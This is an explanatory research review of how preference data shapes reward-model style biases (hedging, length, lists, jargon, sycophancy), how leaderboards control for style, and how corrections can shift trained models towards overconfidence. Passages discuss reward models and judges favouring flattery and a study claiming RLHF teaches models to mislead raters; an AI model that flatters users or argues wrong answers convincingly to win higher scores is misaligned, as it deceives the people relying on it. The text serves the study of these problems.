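Preference data can also train reward models to penalize hedges even when annotators care only about correctness. Suppose language models hedge honestly, so that plain answers are correct 80% of the time and hedged ones 50%. Annotators compare one plain answer with one hedged answer, choose the correct one, and flip a coin if both are correct or both are wrong. If correctness is independent within each pair, the hedged answer is the only correct one in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of pairs. It also wins half of the 50% of pairs where both are correct or both are wrong, so it wins 35% overall. The reward model therefore learns to score a hedge at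 −0.62 in log-odds. This penalty is reasonable when the reward model can't check an answer, because hedged answers are more often wrong. But when it applies the same penalty to a correct answer, it discourages the honest hedging that makes hedges informative.

Fein and colleagues' results fit the idea that training data determines whether a reward model favours or penalises hedging. The three Skywork models share their training, and all penalise hedges heavily, by 23 to 31 points. This is weak evidence, because the other two reward models also penalise hedges.

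Preferences for stated confidence levels probably have a less direct origin. According to Leng and colleagues, the datasets used to train reward models generally contain neither requests for a confidence level nor answers that give one. The reward models must have picked up their preference for high numbers elsewhere, perhaps from confident wording or from what the original language model had learned about ratings. Counting confidence labels in the training data would not have revealed this preference, so an auditor has to append the labels to answers and look at the scores.

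## Preference data: where style preferences come from and how regression adjusts for them

Confidence labels are rare in preference data, but most style features do occur there, and an auditor can count them. For each feature, the auditor subtracts the share of rejected answers that have it from the share of chosen answers that have it. A positive difference pushes training towards rewarding the feature.

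In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted several formats in about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous language models. Lists appeared in 38.8% of chosen answers and 31.7% of rejected ones, and bold text appeared in 7.6% and 4.5%, respectively.

These differences can make a rare feature look harmless. Only pairs in which one answer has the feature and the other lacks it affect its weight. Let b be the share of pairs in which only the chosen answer has the feature, and c the share in which only the rejected one does. Then

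difference in shares = b − c, and loss-minimising weight = log(b / c),

if the model can use nothing else. For bold text, suppose no pair has it in both answers. Then b is 7.6% and c is 4.5%, so the bold answer wins 63% of the pairs that differ. If 3% of pairs have it in both, b is 4.6% and c is 1.5%, and the bold answer wins 75%. For lists, the shares guarantee only that the answer with a list wins at least 55%. Bold text could therefore end up with the larger weight, so an auditor should also count the pairs in which the two answers differ.

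### Do the counts predict what a reward model prefers?

Zhang and colleagues tested several preference models on 200 pairs of answers per format. The answers in each pair were identical except that one had the format removed. The reward model FsfairX-Llama-3-8B was trained on a collection of 700,000 pairs that they had also counted.

| Format | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | FsfairX prefers the version with the format |
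|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| List | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Link | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

The count gives the right direction for all six formats, even where the shares differ by half a point or less. It is a poor measure of strength, since lists have the largest difference in shares but bold text has the highest win rate. The win rates don't measure strength either, because they don't account for the size of each lead.

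The counts predicted Zephyr's preferences less well. Zephyr is a language model trained directly on preferences, and its score for an answer reflects how much more probable that training made the answer. Exclamation marks were slightly rarer in the chosen answers of its training data (22.5% against 24.0%), but Zephyr preferred the versions with them 72% of the time. Bold text and emojis were slightly more common in the chosen answers, but Zephyr preferred the versions without them. Zhang and colleagues call its preference for exclamation marks consistent with its data, although their own count shows a slight difference in the opposite direction.

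They also deleted every pair containing the formats under test from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred lists 51.0% of the time. Then they added pairs in which the chosen answer had a list and the rejected one was the same answer without it. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data (at most about 100 pairs), the preference for lists rose to 71.5%. At 0.7% of the data, that figure reached 77.5%, and the same share of bold-text pairs raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88.0%.

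Such a small number of pairs is probably enough because the two answers in each pair differ only in format. In an ordinary pair, the model can also use many differences in content to lower the loss, but here it can do so only by giving the format more weight. A small batch of these pairs could therefore affect the model more than a larger imbalance spread over ordinary data.

### Five features on controlled pairs

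Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared reward models with their training data and with people's preferences. They studied length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, which here means touching on many points without detail. For each feature, they wrote or collected 100 questions and used double rewrites to make pairs of answers that differ mainly in that feature. A majority vote of three people determined the preferred answer in each pair.

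Skew is how often a model prefers the answer altered to have more of a given feature, and miscalibration is how often the model's choice differs from the human majority's. The ideal skew is the rate at which people prefer the altered answer, which may not be 50%.

Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference collection, disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. They preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs. Two judges who chose jargon independently at the two rates above would disagree 49% of the time, so the reward models' choices on jargon are almost no help in predicting which version people preferred.

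Miscalibration on structure was only 12.6%, but a rule that always picks the more structured answer would disagree with people only about 10% of the time, because people preferred that answer in about nine pairs out of ten. The models preferred it about as often. Similar overall preference rates don't guarantee agreement on individual pairs, as the results on sycophancy show. The reward models preferred the flattering answer about as often as people did, but still disagreed with the majority in 40.6% of pairs. Prompted judges did worse on this feature. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred flattery roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

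The human votes are an unreliable standard for some features. Removing ties and split votes left 85 to 98 pairs per feature, so the margin of error is up to about 10 points. For length, an average of 71.9% of voters sided with the majority. Three people choosing at random between the two answers would average 75%, though "tie" votes may have lowered the observed figure. For vagueness, the researchers judged the answers themselves and knew what they were testing.

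To look for the cause, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the training data. Annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. These rates correspond to log-odds weights of 0.64 and 0.18.

People chose the answer with more jargon in a small majority of the training pairs, but rejected it in four out of five controlled pairs. Jargon often comes with expertise in ordinary answers, but people mostly find it a nuisance when a rewriter adds it to an answer that was already complete. A reward model is trained only on the ordinary pairs, which make it hard to separate a preference for expertise from a preference for jargon.

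However, imbalance in the training data doesn't explain everything. For length and vagueness, the correlation between feature and label in that data was close to the correlation in people's votes on the controlled pairs, and people mostly voted against the longer answer. Counting how often each feature went with the preferred label would probably not have predicted that the reward models favour length.

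Further training again showed that labels can shift these preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues added 500 to 1,000 pairs per feature, and in most of them the rejected answer had been rewritten to show more of that feature. Skew fell by 26 points for jargon, 30 for vagueness and 15 for length. Miscalibration clearly fell only for jargon (by 17 points, interval 3 to 31) and vagueness (by 23, interval 9 to 36). It rose by about 4 or 5 points for structure and sycophancy, well within the margin of error.

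### Features that nobody listed in advance

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, extract features from the preference data, so an auditor isn't limited to the features that come to mind. They convert both answers in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, subtract one list from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network describes each difference with a few active features, here about 4 out of 32. A language model then names each feature from examples, and a logistic regression estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

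They applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. On average, the features' improvement over chance in predicting the labels was about two thirds as large as a trained reward model's.

Annotators' preferences about hedging and confidence varied by dataset. In Anthropic's HH data, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 points less often. On Reddit, definitive and unqualified answers won 8 points more often. But in PRISM, where annotators discussed contentious subjects such as abortion, answers that asserted definite opinions won 8 points less often. The HH feature combines uncertainty with deflection, so it doesn't show that annotators disliked hedging itself. A reward model could still learn to penalise both, a risk that Movva and colleagues flag.

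In another dataset, Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 points less often. Sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts, and three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centre or left, so they were probably rejecting digressions rather than sustainability itself. A reward model trained on these choices may still give such answers lower scores when sustainability is relevant.

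Refusal was the feature with the strongest effect on votes in the Chatbot Arena data. Refusals won 31 points less often, and the answers that beat them often contained unsafe content. A reward model trained on these votes scored 8.9% on the safety part of *REWARDBENCH 2*, where guessing scores 25%. After Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, the score rose to 46.2%.

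### Regression when pairs cannot be rewritten

Sometimes an auditor has only existing answers and votes. Regression can then estimate the effect of style by adding it to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = (quality of A − quality of B) + sum of (coefficient × style difference).

On a leaderboard, "quality" is one number for each language model, fitted to all the votes on its answers. The method works because the same model's answers are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than its opponent's. If model A's answers were always twice as long as model B's, we couldn't use votes between the two to separate the effect of quality from that of length.

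Suppose A and B meet 1,000 times, and the style difference is +1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter.

| Pairs | A wins | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A's answer longer (800) | 560 (70%) | 0.85 |
| A's answer shorter (200) | 80 (40%) | −0.41 |
| All 1,000 | 640 (64%) | 0.58 |

The quality gap plus the length coefficient equals 0.85, and the gap minus the coefficient equals −0.41, so the gap is 0.22 and the coefficient is 0.63. If the answers were equally long, A would win 55.5% of the time instead of 64%.

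Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto introduced length-controlled AlpacaEval in 2024 to correct an automatic judge's results for answer length. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a language model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. The length-controlled version fits a regression with a length term to GPT-4's verdicts, then predicts the win rate with the length difference set to zero.

*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) applied the approach to human votes. It controlled for length and for the numbers of Markdown headers, bold elements and lists. It divided the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens therefore differ by 0.33, and answers of 500 and 520 tokens by 0.02. Length had by far the largest coefficient. With these controls,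 GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

The list of controls has grown since. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji count and five levels of sentiment in 2025. The leaderboard in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, from September 2025, also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, stopped applying style control by default on its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style had different effects there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two biases in votes collected during ongoing chats, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns.

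### When style is part of quality

Hardly anyone would object to removing the effect of position, since appearing on the left doesn't make an answer better. Length and formatting, however, can be related to quality. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, a worked explanation can make an answer to a reasoning problem both longer and more likely to be right. The regression then attributes to length votes that people cast because of the reasoning.

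In the invented example, the coefficient of 0.63 could reflect the effect of length itself, the effect of better content in longer answers, or a mixture. We can't determine which from the votes. A's fair win rate is 55.5% if the coefficient is entirely due to length, and 64% if it is entirely due to content. Unless one of the two effects is negative, the fair win rate is between these figures, so an auditor should report both.

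Style can also improve an answer, as when a list makes instructions easier to follow. Adjusting for lists then removes something readers value. Li and colleagues concede that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation.

If annotators like lists, a reward model that rewards lists has learned its labels correctly. In support of this, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people preferred the structured answers as often as the reward models did. Zhang and colleagues would call the same preference a bias, because they expect an unbiased model to prefer each version 50% of the time. That standard makes sense only if format should never matter. The rate at which people prefer each version is a better standard for a score that is supposed to predict their preferences.

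Labels can favour a style that annotators dislike, such as jargon. A reward model that learns to reward jargon fits its labels but is wrong about what people want. Annotators' preferences can also conflict with the purpose of the score. Wu and Aji found in *Style Over Substance* that judges sometimes rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A reward model that reproduces this preference will sometimes reward factual errors.

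Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove that removing a feature and checking whether accuracy falls is an unreliable test of whether the feature is spurious, at least for linear models with more features than training examples. In their simplest example, restated in terms of answers, quality is 2 × correctness + 2 × clarity, and length is correctness + α × clarity. Length therefore adds no information about quality beyond the other two. The only training example has correctness 1 and clarity 0, so its length is 1 and its quality is 2.

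Many sets of weights fit this example perfectly, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without length as a feature, training gives correctness a weight of 2 and clarity a weight of 0. With length, it gives correctness and length a weight of 1 each. Because length includes α × clarity, the second model in effect gives clarity a weight of α. The training example is the same whether α is 2 or −2. When α is 2, the model with length predicts exactly right and removing length makes the predictions worse, but when α is −2, removing length makes them better.

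A drop in accuracy when a feature is removed doesn't prove that the feature was part of quality, because the model may have used it as a substitute for something the training data didn't teach. Balancing the data so that the feature no longer predicts the label doesn't guarantee a better result either. In Khani and Liang's experiments, which used photographs and online comments rather than reward models, removing the feature also lowered average accuracy, with large differences between groups.

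An auditor who crosses correctness with style, as RM-Bench does, doesn't have to decide whether style is a merit, because no style should make a wrong answer beat a correct one. The auditor can also avoid that decision with controlled pairs, by having people judge the same pairs as the reward model and comparing how often each prefers a given style.

With existing pairs, the auditor can fit the same regression to people's votes and to the reward model's choices. Suppose a reward model prefers A's answer in 85% of the pairs where it is longer and 30% of those where it is shorter. Its length coefficient is 1.29 and its quality gap is 0.44, both about twice the voters' values of 0.63 and 0.22. A more consistent judge has larger coefficients on everything, so this model is more consistent than the voters but favours length about as much as they do, relative to everything else that separates A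 from B. The auditor should therefore compare the ratio of the length coefficient to the quality gap, which is 2.9 for the reward model and 2.8 for the voters. A much higher ratio for the reward model would suggest that it relies on length more than the voters do, whether or not they were right to favour length.

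## Correcting a style preference, and what happens when a model is trained on the result

An auditor who blames a reward model's errors on a style preference can test that diagnosis by removing the preference. If the diagnosis is right, most of those errors should disappear, while the model's other judgements stay about the same. Developers also want to remove the preference so that they can use the corrected scores to select answers and train language models. A correction can pass the auditor's test and still fail when the scores are used for selection or training.

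### Removing a direction from the internal representation

Fein and colleagues corrected their five reward models without retraining them. Just before its output layer, a reward model represents an answer as a list of numbers, h. They changed this list as follows:

1. Run the reward model on pairs of texts that differ in the style feature, such as hedged and plain versions of the same answer, and record h for each.
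2. Average h over the hedged versions and over the plain ones, and subtract one average from the other.
3. Scale the difference to length 1. The result, p, is the direction in which hedged answers differ from plain ones.
4. For every new answer, subtract the part of h that lies along p:

h_new = h − α (p · h) p.

Here p · h means multiplying the matching entries of p and h and adding the products. α sets how much of the component along p to remove, and α = 1 removes all of it.

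For example, suppose h has only two entries, and long answers average (6, 3) while short ones average (2, 3). The difference is (4, 0), so p = (1, 0). If the output layer adds half the first entry to the second, the average long answer scores 6 and the average short one 4. Removing the component of h along p sets the first entry to 0, so both then score 3.

If the output layer is a plain weighted sum with weights w, subtracting α times the component of h along p has the same effect as replacing w with w − α (w · p) p. The method therefore changes only how the last layer weights what the network computes from the text, so it takes little compute. A few hundred questions per dataset were usually enough to find a direction. But the output layer also loses any other information that lies along p. If long answers in the pairs also explain more, the corrected model will give less credit for explanation.

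Fein and colleagues built the length direction from concise and verbose correct solutions to GSM8K problems. The table shows how often each corrected model scored the correct solution above the wrong one, and how much accuracy changed when the correct solution was verbose.

| Reward model | Concise, corrected | Verbose, corrected | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 45.8% | 46.6% | +34.2 | +0.8 |
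| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.3% | 69.8% | −7.5 | −5.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 78.9% | 75.9% | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.5% | 81.4% | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.9% | 75.5% | −25.0 | −6.4 |

These results help address the concern that the language model introduced mistakes when it lengthened the solutions for the original test. Mistakes differ from one solution to the next, so they should mostly cancel out of an average difference. Removing that difference closed about three quarters of the gap for three of the four newer models, which suggests that those models were reacting to something the verbose solutions had in common, possibly length or the rewriter's style. Most of the gap remained for Skywork-Llama-8B, so the diagnosis is weaker for that model. DeBERTa lost its preference for long solutions and ended up slightly below chance.

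The correction for hedging worked better. It cut the four newer models' loss of accuracy on hedged correct answers from 23–31 points to between −1.5 and 1.8. The corrected models' preferences between plain and hedged answers were also more sensible. Before the correction, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the plain version of the correct answer on 95.8% of the MMLU questions it ranked correctly and 82.3% of those it got wrong. After the correction, the figures were 75.1% and 40.6%. If we assume bell curves of equal width, both groups shifted by about the same amount (1.1 standard deviations), as we would expect if a fixed penalty for hedging had been masking an existing dependence on the model's own uncertainty.

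### What the correction did to other judgements

A correction is of little use if it makes the model worse overall. On *REWARDBENCH 2*, mean accuracy over the five models was 70.1% before any correction, 69.3% after removing the length direction, 70.1% after removing the hedging direction, and 69.3% after removing both along with directions for an answer's position in a list. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9 points with the length correction. Fein and colleagues conclude that the corrections did no significant harm, but they allowed a loss of up to 5 points, about the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard.

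The length direction came from mathematics problems but also worked on this benchmark's more varied prompts. With the correction, DeBERTa's correlation between length and score fell from 0.611 to 0.067, while AllenAI-Llama-8B's rose from 0.37 to 0.44. The correction had reduced AllenAI-Llama-8B's penalty on verbose solutions, but an auditor who looked only at correlations would conclude that it had made the model more biased.

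Removing too much can destroy useful information. Fein and colleagues varied the correction strength, α, when testing how well the confidence label a reward model prefers correlates with its success on the question. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with α = 1 but fell to 0.01 with α = 1.5. For Skywork-Llama-8B, α = 1 cut it from 0.35 to 0.13, while α = 0.5 left it unchanged. A developer therefore has to choose α separately for each reward model, using data that isn't in the final test.

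### Agreement with the user

The preference for answers that agree with the user was hard to correct with this method. Fein and colleagues added a user's opinion to each question ("I think the answer is ...") and checked whether the reward model favoured that answer. On questions where the models had ranked the answers correctly without the opinion, they favoured a mistaken user's answer between 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of the time.

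Removing the direction for agreement reduced both harmful and helpful agreement. On BigBench questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B followed mistaken users less often (16.0%, down from 36.5%), and on questions it got wrong by itself, it also followed correct users less often (16.8%, down from 57.0%). But AllenAI-Llama-8B got worse in both respects on GSM8K, following mistaken users more often (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and correct users far less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

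The internal representations suggest why. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers on them to tell agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one, and got an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.77. The same kind of classifier got between 0.84 and 1.00 when telling long answers from short ones. Removing a direction can change how much weight a reward model gives to the user's opinion, but it can't make the model better at distinguishing correct opinions from mistaken ones.

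### Other corrections

Post-hoc calibration, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs only scores and lengths. It fits a smooth curve to the average score at each length and subtracts the curve from the scores. This is correct if the score is the sum of a part that depends only on length and a part that is unrelated to length.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared calibration with a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character and with their own method. Theirs finds neurons whose activity tracks one of five style features and sets them to their median values, which affects less than 2% of the neurons. These are the results for the reward model FsfairX on RM-Bench, whose hard comparisons give the better answer the plainer style:

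| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Post-hoc calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neurons set to medians | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Calibration reversed the model's style bias, but a developer who saw only the hard column would think it had improved the model by 30 points. Under the bell-curve assumption, elaborate style added 0.60 standard deviations to an answer's lead before calibration and subtracted 0.30 afterwards, while the contribution of quality fell slightly, from 0.60 to 0.54. Shinoda and colleagues present their method as free of such trade-offs, but it is hard to find any effect of it on this reward model.

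Retraining takes more compute. One approach, RRM, adds pairs in which the losing answer was written for a different question, so that an answer can't win on style alone. Liu and colleagues used a version of RRM as a baseline for BiasReducer, which they released in September 2026. This baseline gained an average of 4.2 points on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, 4.8 on Arena-StyleConflict and 4.6 on JudgeBiasBench. A second baseline, further training on pairs with one attribute rewritten, gained only 2.0 points on the hard comparisons.

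BiasReducer edits the weights of the output layer:

w_new = w − λ (w · C) / (C · C) × C.

If we scale C to length 1 and rename λ as α, this is the edit that Fein and colleagues make. The two methods differ in how they choose the direction and strength of the edit. Liu and colleagues train a small network to represent attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy, using both natural differences between answers and controlled rewrites. A separate term in the training captures changes that all rewrites share, so that the rewriter's habits aren't included in the attributes. They take C to be the direction in h that varies with an attribute, and set λ to the value that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preferences by more than a fixed amount. For each new dataset, they rank the attributes without using its labels and apply one or more edits.

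With several edits, the five reward models gained an average of 8.3 points on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. The first two gains may not reflect better judgement of quality, because a new preference for plain or short answers, like the one calibration gave FsfairX, would also raise both scores. For example, InternLM2-7B-Reward rose from 50.7% to 69.6% on Arena-StyleConflict, but without its accuracy on votes for the longer answer, we can't tell whether it got better at judging quality.

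### Using corrected scores to choose and train

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to see what a correction does in use. Fein and colleagues had each reward model pick one of 64 solutions to each of 807 GSM8K problems. Removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, and almost all of the improvement came from DeBERTa. Calibration, which had nearly eliminated the pooled correlation between length and score on AlpacaEval, lowered the average to 61.2%, and AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 3.6 points.

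Their own method also failed once. On AlpacaEval's general instructions, it reduced AllenAI-Llama-8B's measured bias, bringing the correlation within prompts from −0.06 to −0.01, but the chosen answers got worse. An automatic judge, adjusted for length, preferred the corrected model's picks to the original model's only 46.2% of the time.

Shinoda and colleagues used FsfairX to pick the best and worst of several answers, then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on those choices. Calibrating FsfairX made the trained model's answers 19% shorter. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.8% to 43.1% with the adjustment for length, but fell from 49.7% to 47.1% without it. Whether calibration helped therefore depends on whether one thinks the adjustment is fair.

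### A length penalty and its side effects

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing one style preference from a reward can move a trained model towards another, an effect the paper calls reward bias substitution. The objection applies to corrections of this kind in general, including the one in the earlier direction-removal paper, which Max Lamparth and Daniel Fein co-wrote.

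They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small assistant model, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted λ points from each score for every 100 tokens in the answer, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting for 600 steps with each of four random seeds.

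| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, where the model picks from given options, didn't change, and its tendency to switch answers to agree with a user didn't change significantly. When the model was trained without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the changes.

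Lamparth and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the rise in confidence. Hedges make answers longer, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models already give hedged answers lower scores. With λ = 8, a ten-token hedge lowers an answer's score by an extra 0.8 points. If two answers would otherwise score equally, the Bradley-Terry formula then gives the unhedged one a 69% chance of winning.

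It is less clear that the loss of accuracy has the same cause. Confidence rises by only 4 points, while accuracy falls by 15. A model pushed to be brief may also leave out facts that would have led it to the answer. If a grader accepts any text that contains the right name, longer answers also have more chances to include it, an advantage they don't have on a multiple-choice test. An auditor repeating the experiment should grade only the final answer and also ask the penalised model for longer answers to see whether its accuracy recovers.

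Lamparth and colleagues also used fixed values of λ for the length penalty, instead of estimating how much the reward model relied on length and subtracting that. Skywork-Llama-8B already penalised verbose solutions in mathematics and had only a weak preference for longer answers to general instructions. The experiment therefore shows, for one language model and one reward model, that a length penalty can do harm that measuring length would miss. A smaller, fitted correction might do less harm.

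Confidence can also rise without accuracy because the task is faulty. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions about a story, but its input always breaks off before the relevant passage. Training can't then make it more accurate. Raters will still prefer some wrong answers to others, so the model can only raise its score by arguing more convincingly. It will look as if it had learned to deceive, even though it never received the passage it needed to answer correctly. Before accepting a result of this kind, such as the claim in the title of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), one should check how well a person or a stronger model does with exactly the same input.

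### Why an audit can't tell the outcomes apart

Lamparth and colleagues distinguish four main outcomes of a correction. In a success, the trained model's true quality rises and no other unwanted style feature changes. In a contaminated success, quality rises but another unwanted style feature changes. In bias substitution, another such feature changes and quality doesn't rise. In overcorrection, quality falls and the other features don't change. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can always distinguish these outcomes, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in the audit.

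The proof starts from a known result about RLHF with a penalty for drift. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the original model) × e^(score / β).

The result of training therefore depends on both the reward model's scores and the answers that the original language model tends to write. An audit with a fixed set of answers contains no information about which answers the model tends to write. So Lamparth and colleagues change only the language model and keep the audit, the reward model and the correction the same.

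A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the score is quality plus length, and the correction removes length. Every feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in the original model's answers, and β is 1. In this setting, training shifts the average of each feature by that feature's covariance with the score. Removing length from the score then changes each average by minus the feature's correlation with length. Here are four language models whose answers differ only in these correlations:

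| Quality and length | Confidence and length | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Bias substitution |
| +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Overcorrection |

Length falls by 1 in every row. The audit is identical in all four cases, so any accuracy, correlation or calibration figure computed from it is also identical.

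The example also shows that Lamparth and colleagues' phrase "redirected pressure" can mislead. Confidence has no weight in the reward before or after the correction. It rises in the third row because this language model's longer answers are less confident, so rewarding length had been lowering confidence.

The theorem shows that a bad outcome can follow a good audit result, but not how often this happens. Some failures are easy to see in an audit, such as FsfairX's reversal on RM-Bench. The theorem also depends on the audit's answers coming from a source other than the language model that developers will train. Sampling answers from each of the four models would have revealed the correlations in the table. That is a good reason to audit with such samples, although they will contain few of the unusual answers that a model can reach after long training.

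Even then, accuracy would not reflect changes in scale. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but affects training in the same way as halving β, so the model drifts further. Corrections do change the scale. When Fein and colleagues removed the hedging direction from one of the Skywork models, the average lead it gave better answers on *REWARDBENCH 2* shrank from 20.2 points to 5.2, while its accuracy changed by 0.1 points. With the same β, training on the corrected scores would be roughly like training on the old ones with four times the drift penalty.

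### Evidence that would be enough

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that an auditor can tell the outcomes apart by measuring true quality and every unwanted feature in the answers of models trained with the original reward and with the corrected one. This is close to true by definition, because those measurements define the outcomes. They are hard to make because nobody has a complete list of unwanted features, so an auditor can claim at most that none of the features they measured got worse.

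The definition of a contaminated success counts any change in another unwanted feature, whatever its direction. It seems harsh to apply that label to a correction that shortened answers and also made them less sycophantic. An auditor should report the direction of each change. The auditor should also decide beforehand how large a change matters, because with finite samples no average stays exactly the same.

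They recommend testing a correction with at least two language models from different families, using best-of-N sampling or a short training run. The report should give the changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and scale alongside correctness and the usual audit score. Sycophancy is included partly because it correlates with length. Eight language models gave a total of 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for model and prompt (interval 109 to 140). A length penalty could therefore favour siding with the user, though it didn't measurably do so in their own experiment.

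By this standard, none of the 30 published corrections surveyed has been shown to remove a bias without side effects. In five of the papers, true quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of those the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the method. Twelve others reported better quality in selected answers or trained models but didn't track a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on quality in use. None of the 30 measured confidence in the answers that a corrected reward produced. Many of the corrections may have worked, but the evidence to establish this is missing.

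BiasReducer comes closer than most to meeting the requirements for testing an edited reward model. Liu and colleagues used RM-Mistral-7B, before and after editing, to select answers from Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and to train both models with GRPO. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the resulting answers for quality, unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy. The edited reward model led to less unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy at about the same quality. The experiment meets the requirement for two families of language models, but it used only one reward model.

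But the three ratings don't include confidence, which is the feature that changed in the length-penalty experiment. Sycophancy is one of the attributes that BiasReducer can edit, so its decline may be a direct effect of the edits and is weak evidence about features they left alone. A general quality rating is also a weak substitute for a measure of correctness, since a judge may not notice that fluent answers have become slightly more confident and slightly more often wrong. Liu and colleagues could give the trained models factual questions with known answers, ask how confident they are, and compare accuracy and stated confidence with and without the edits.
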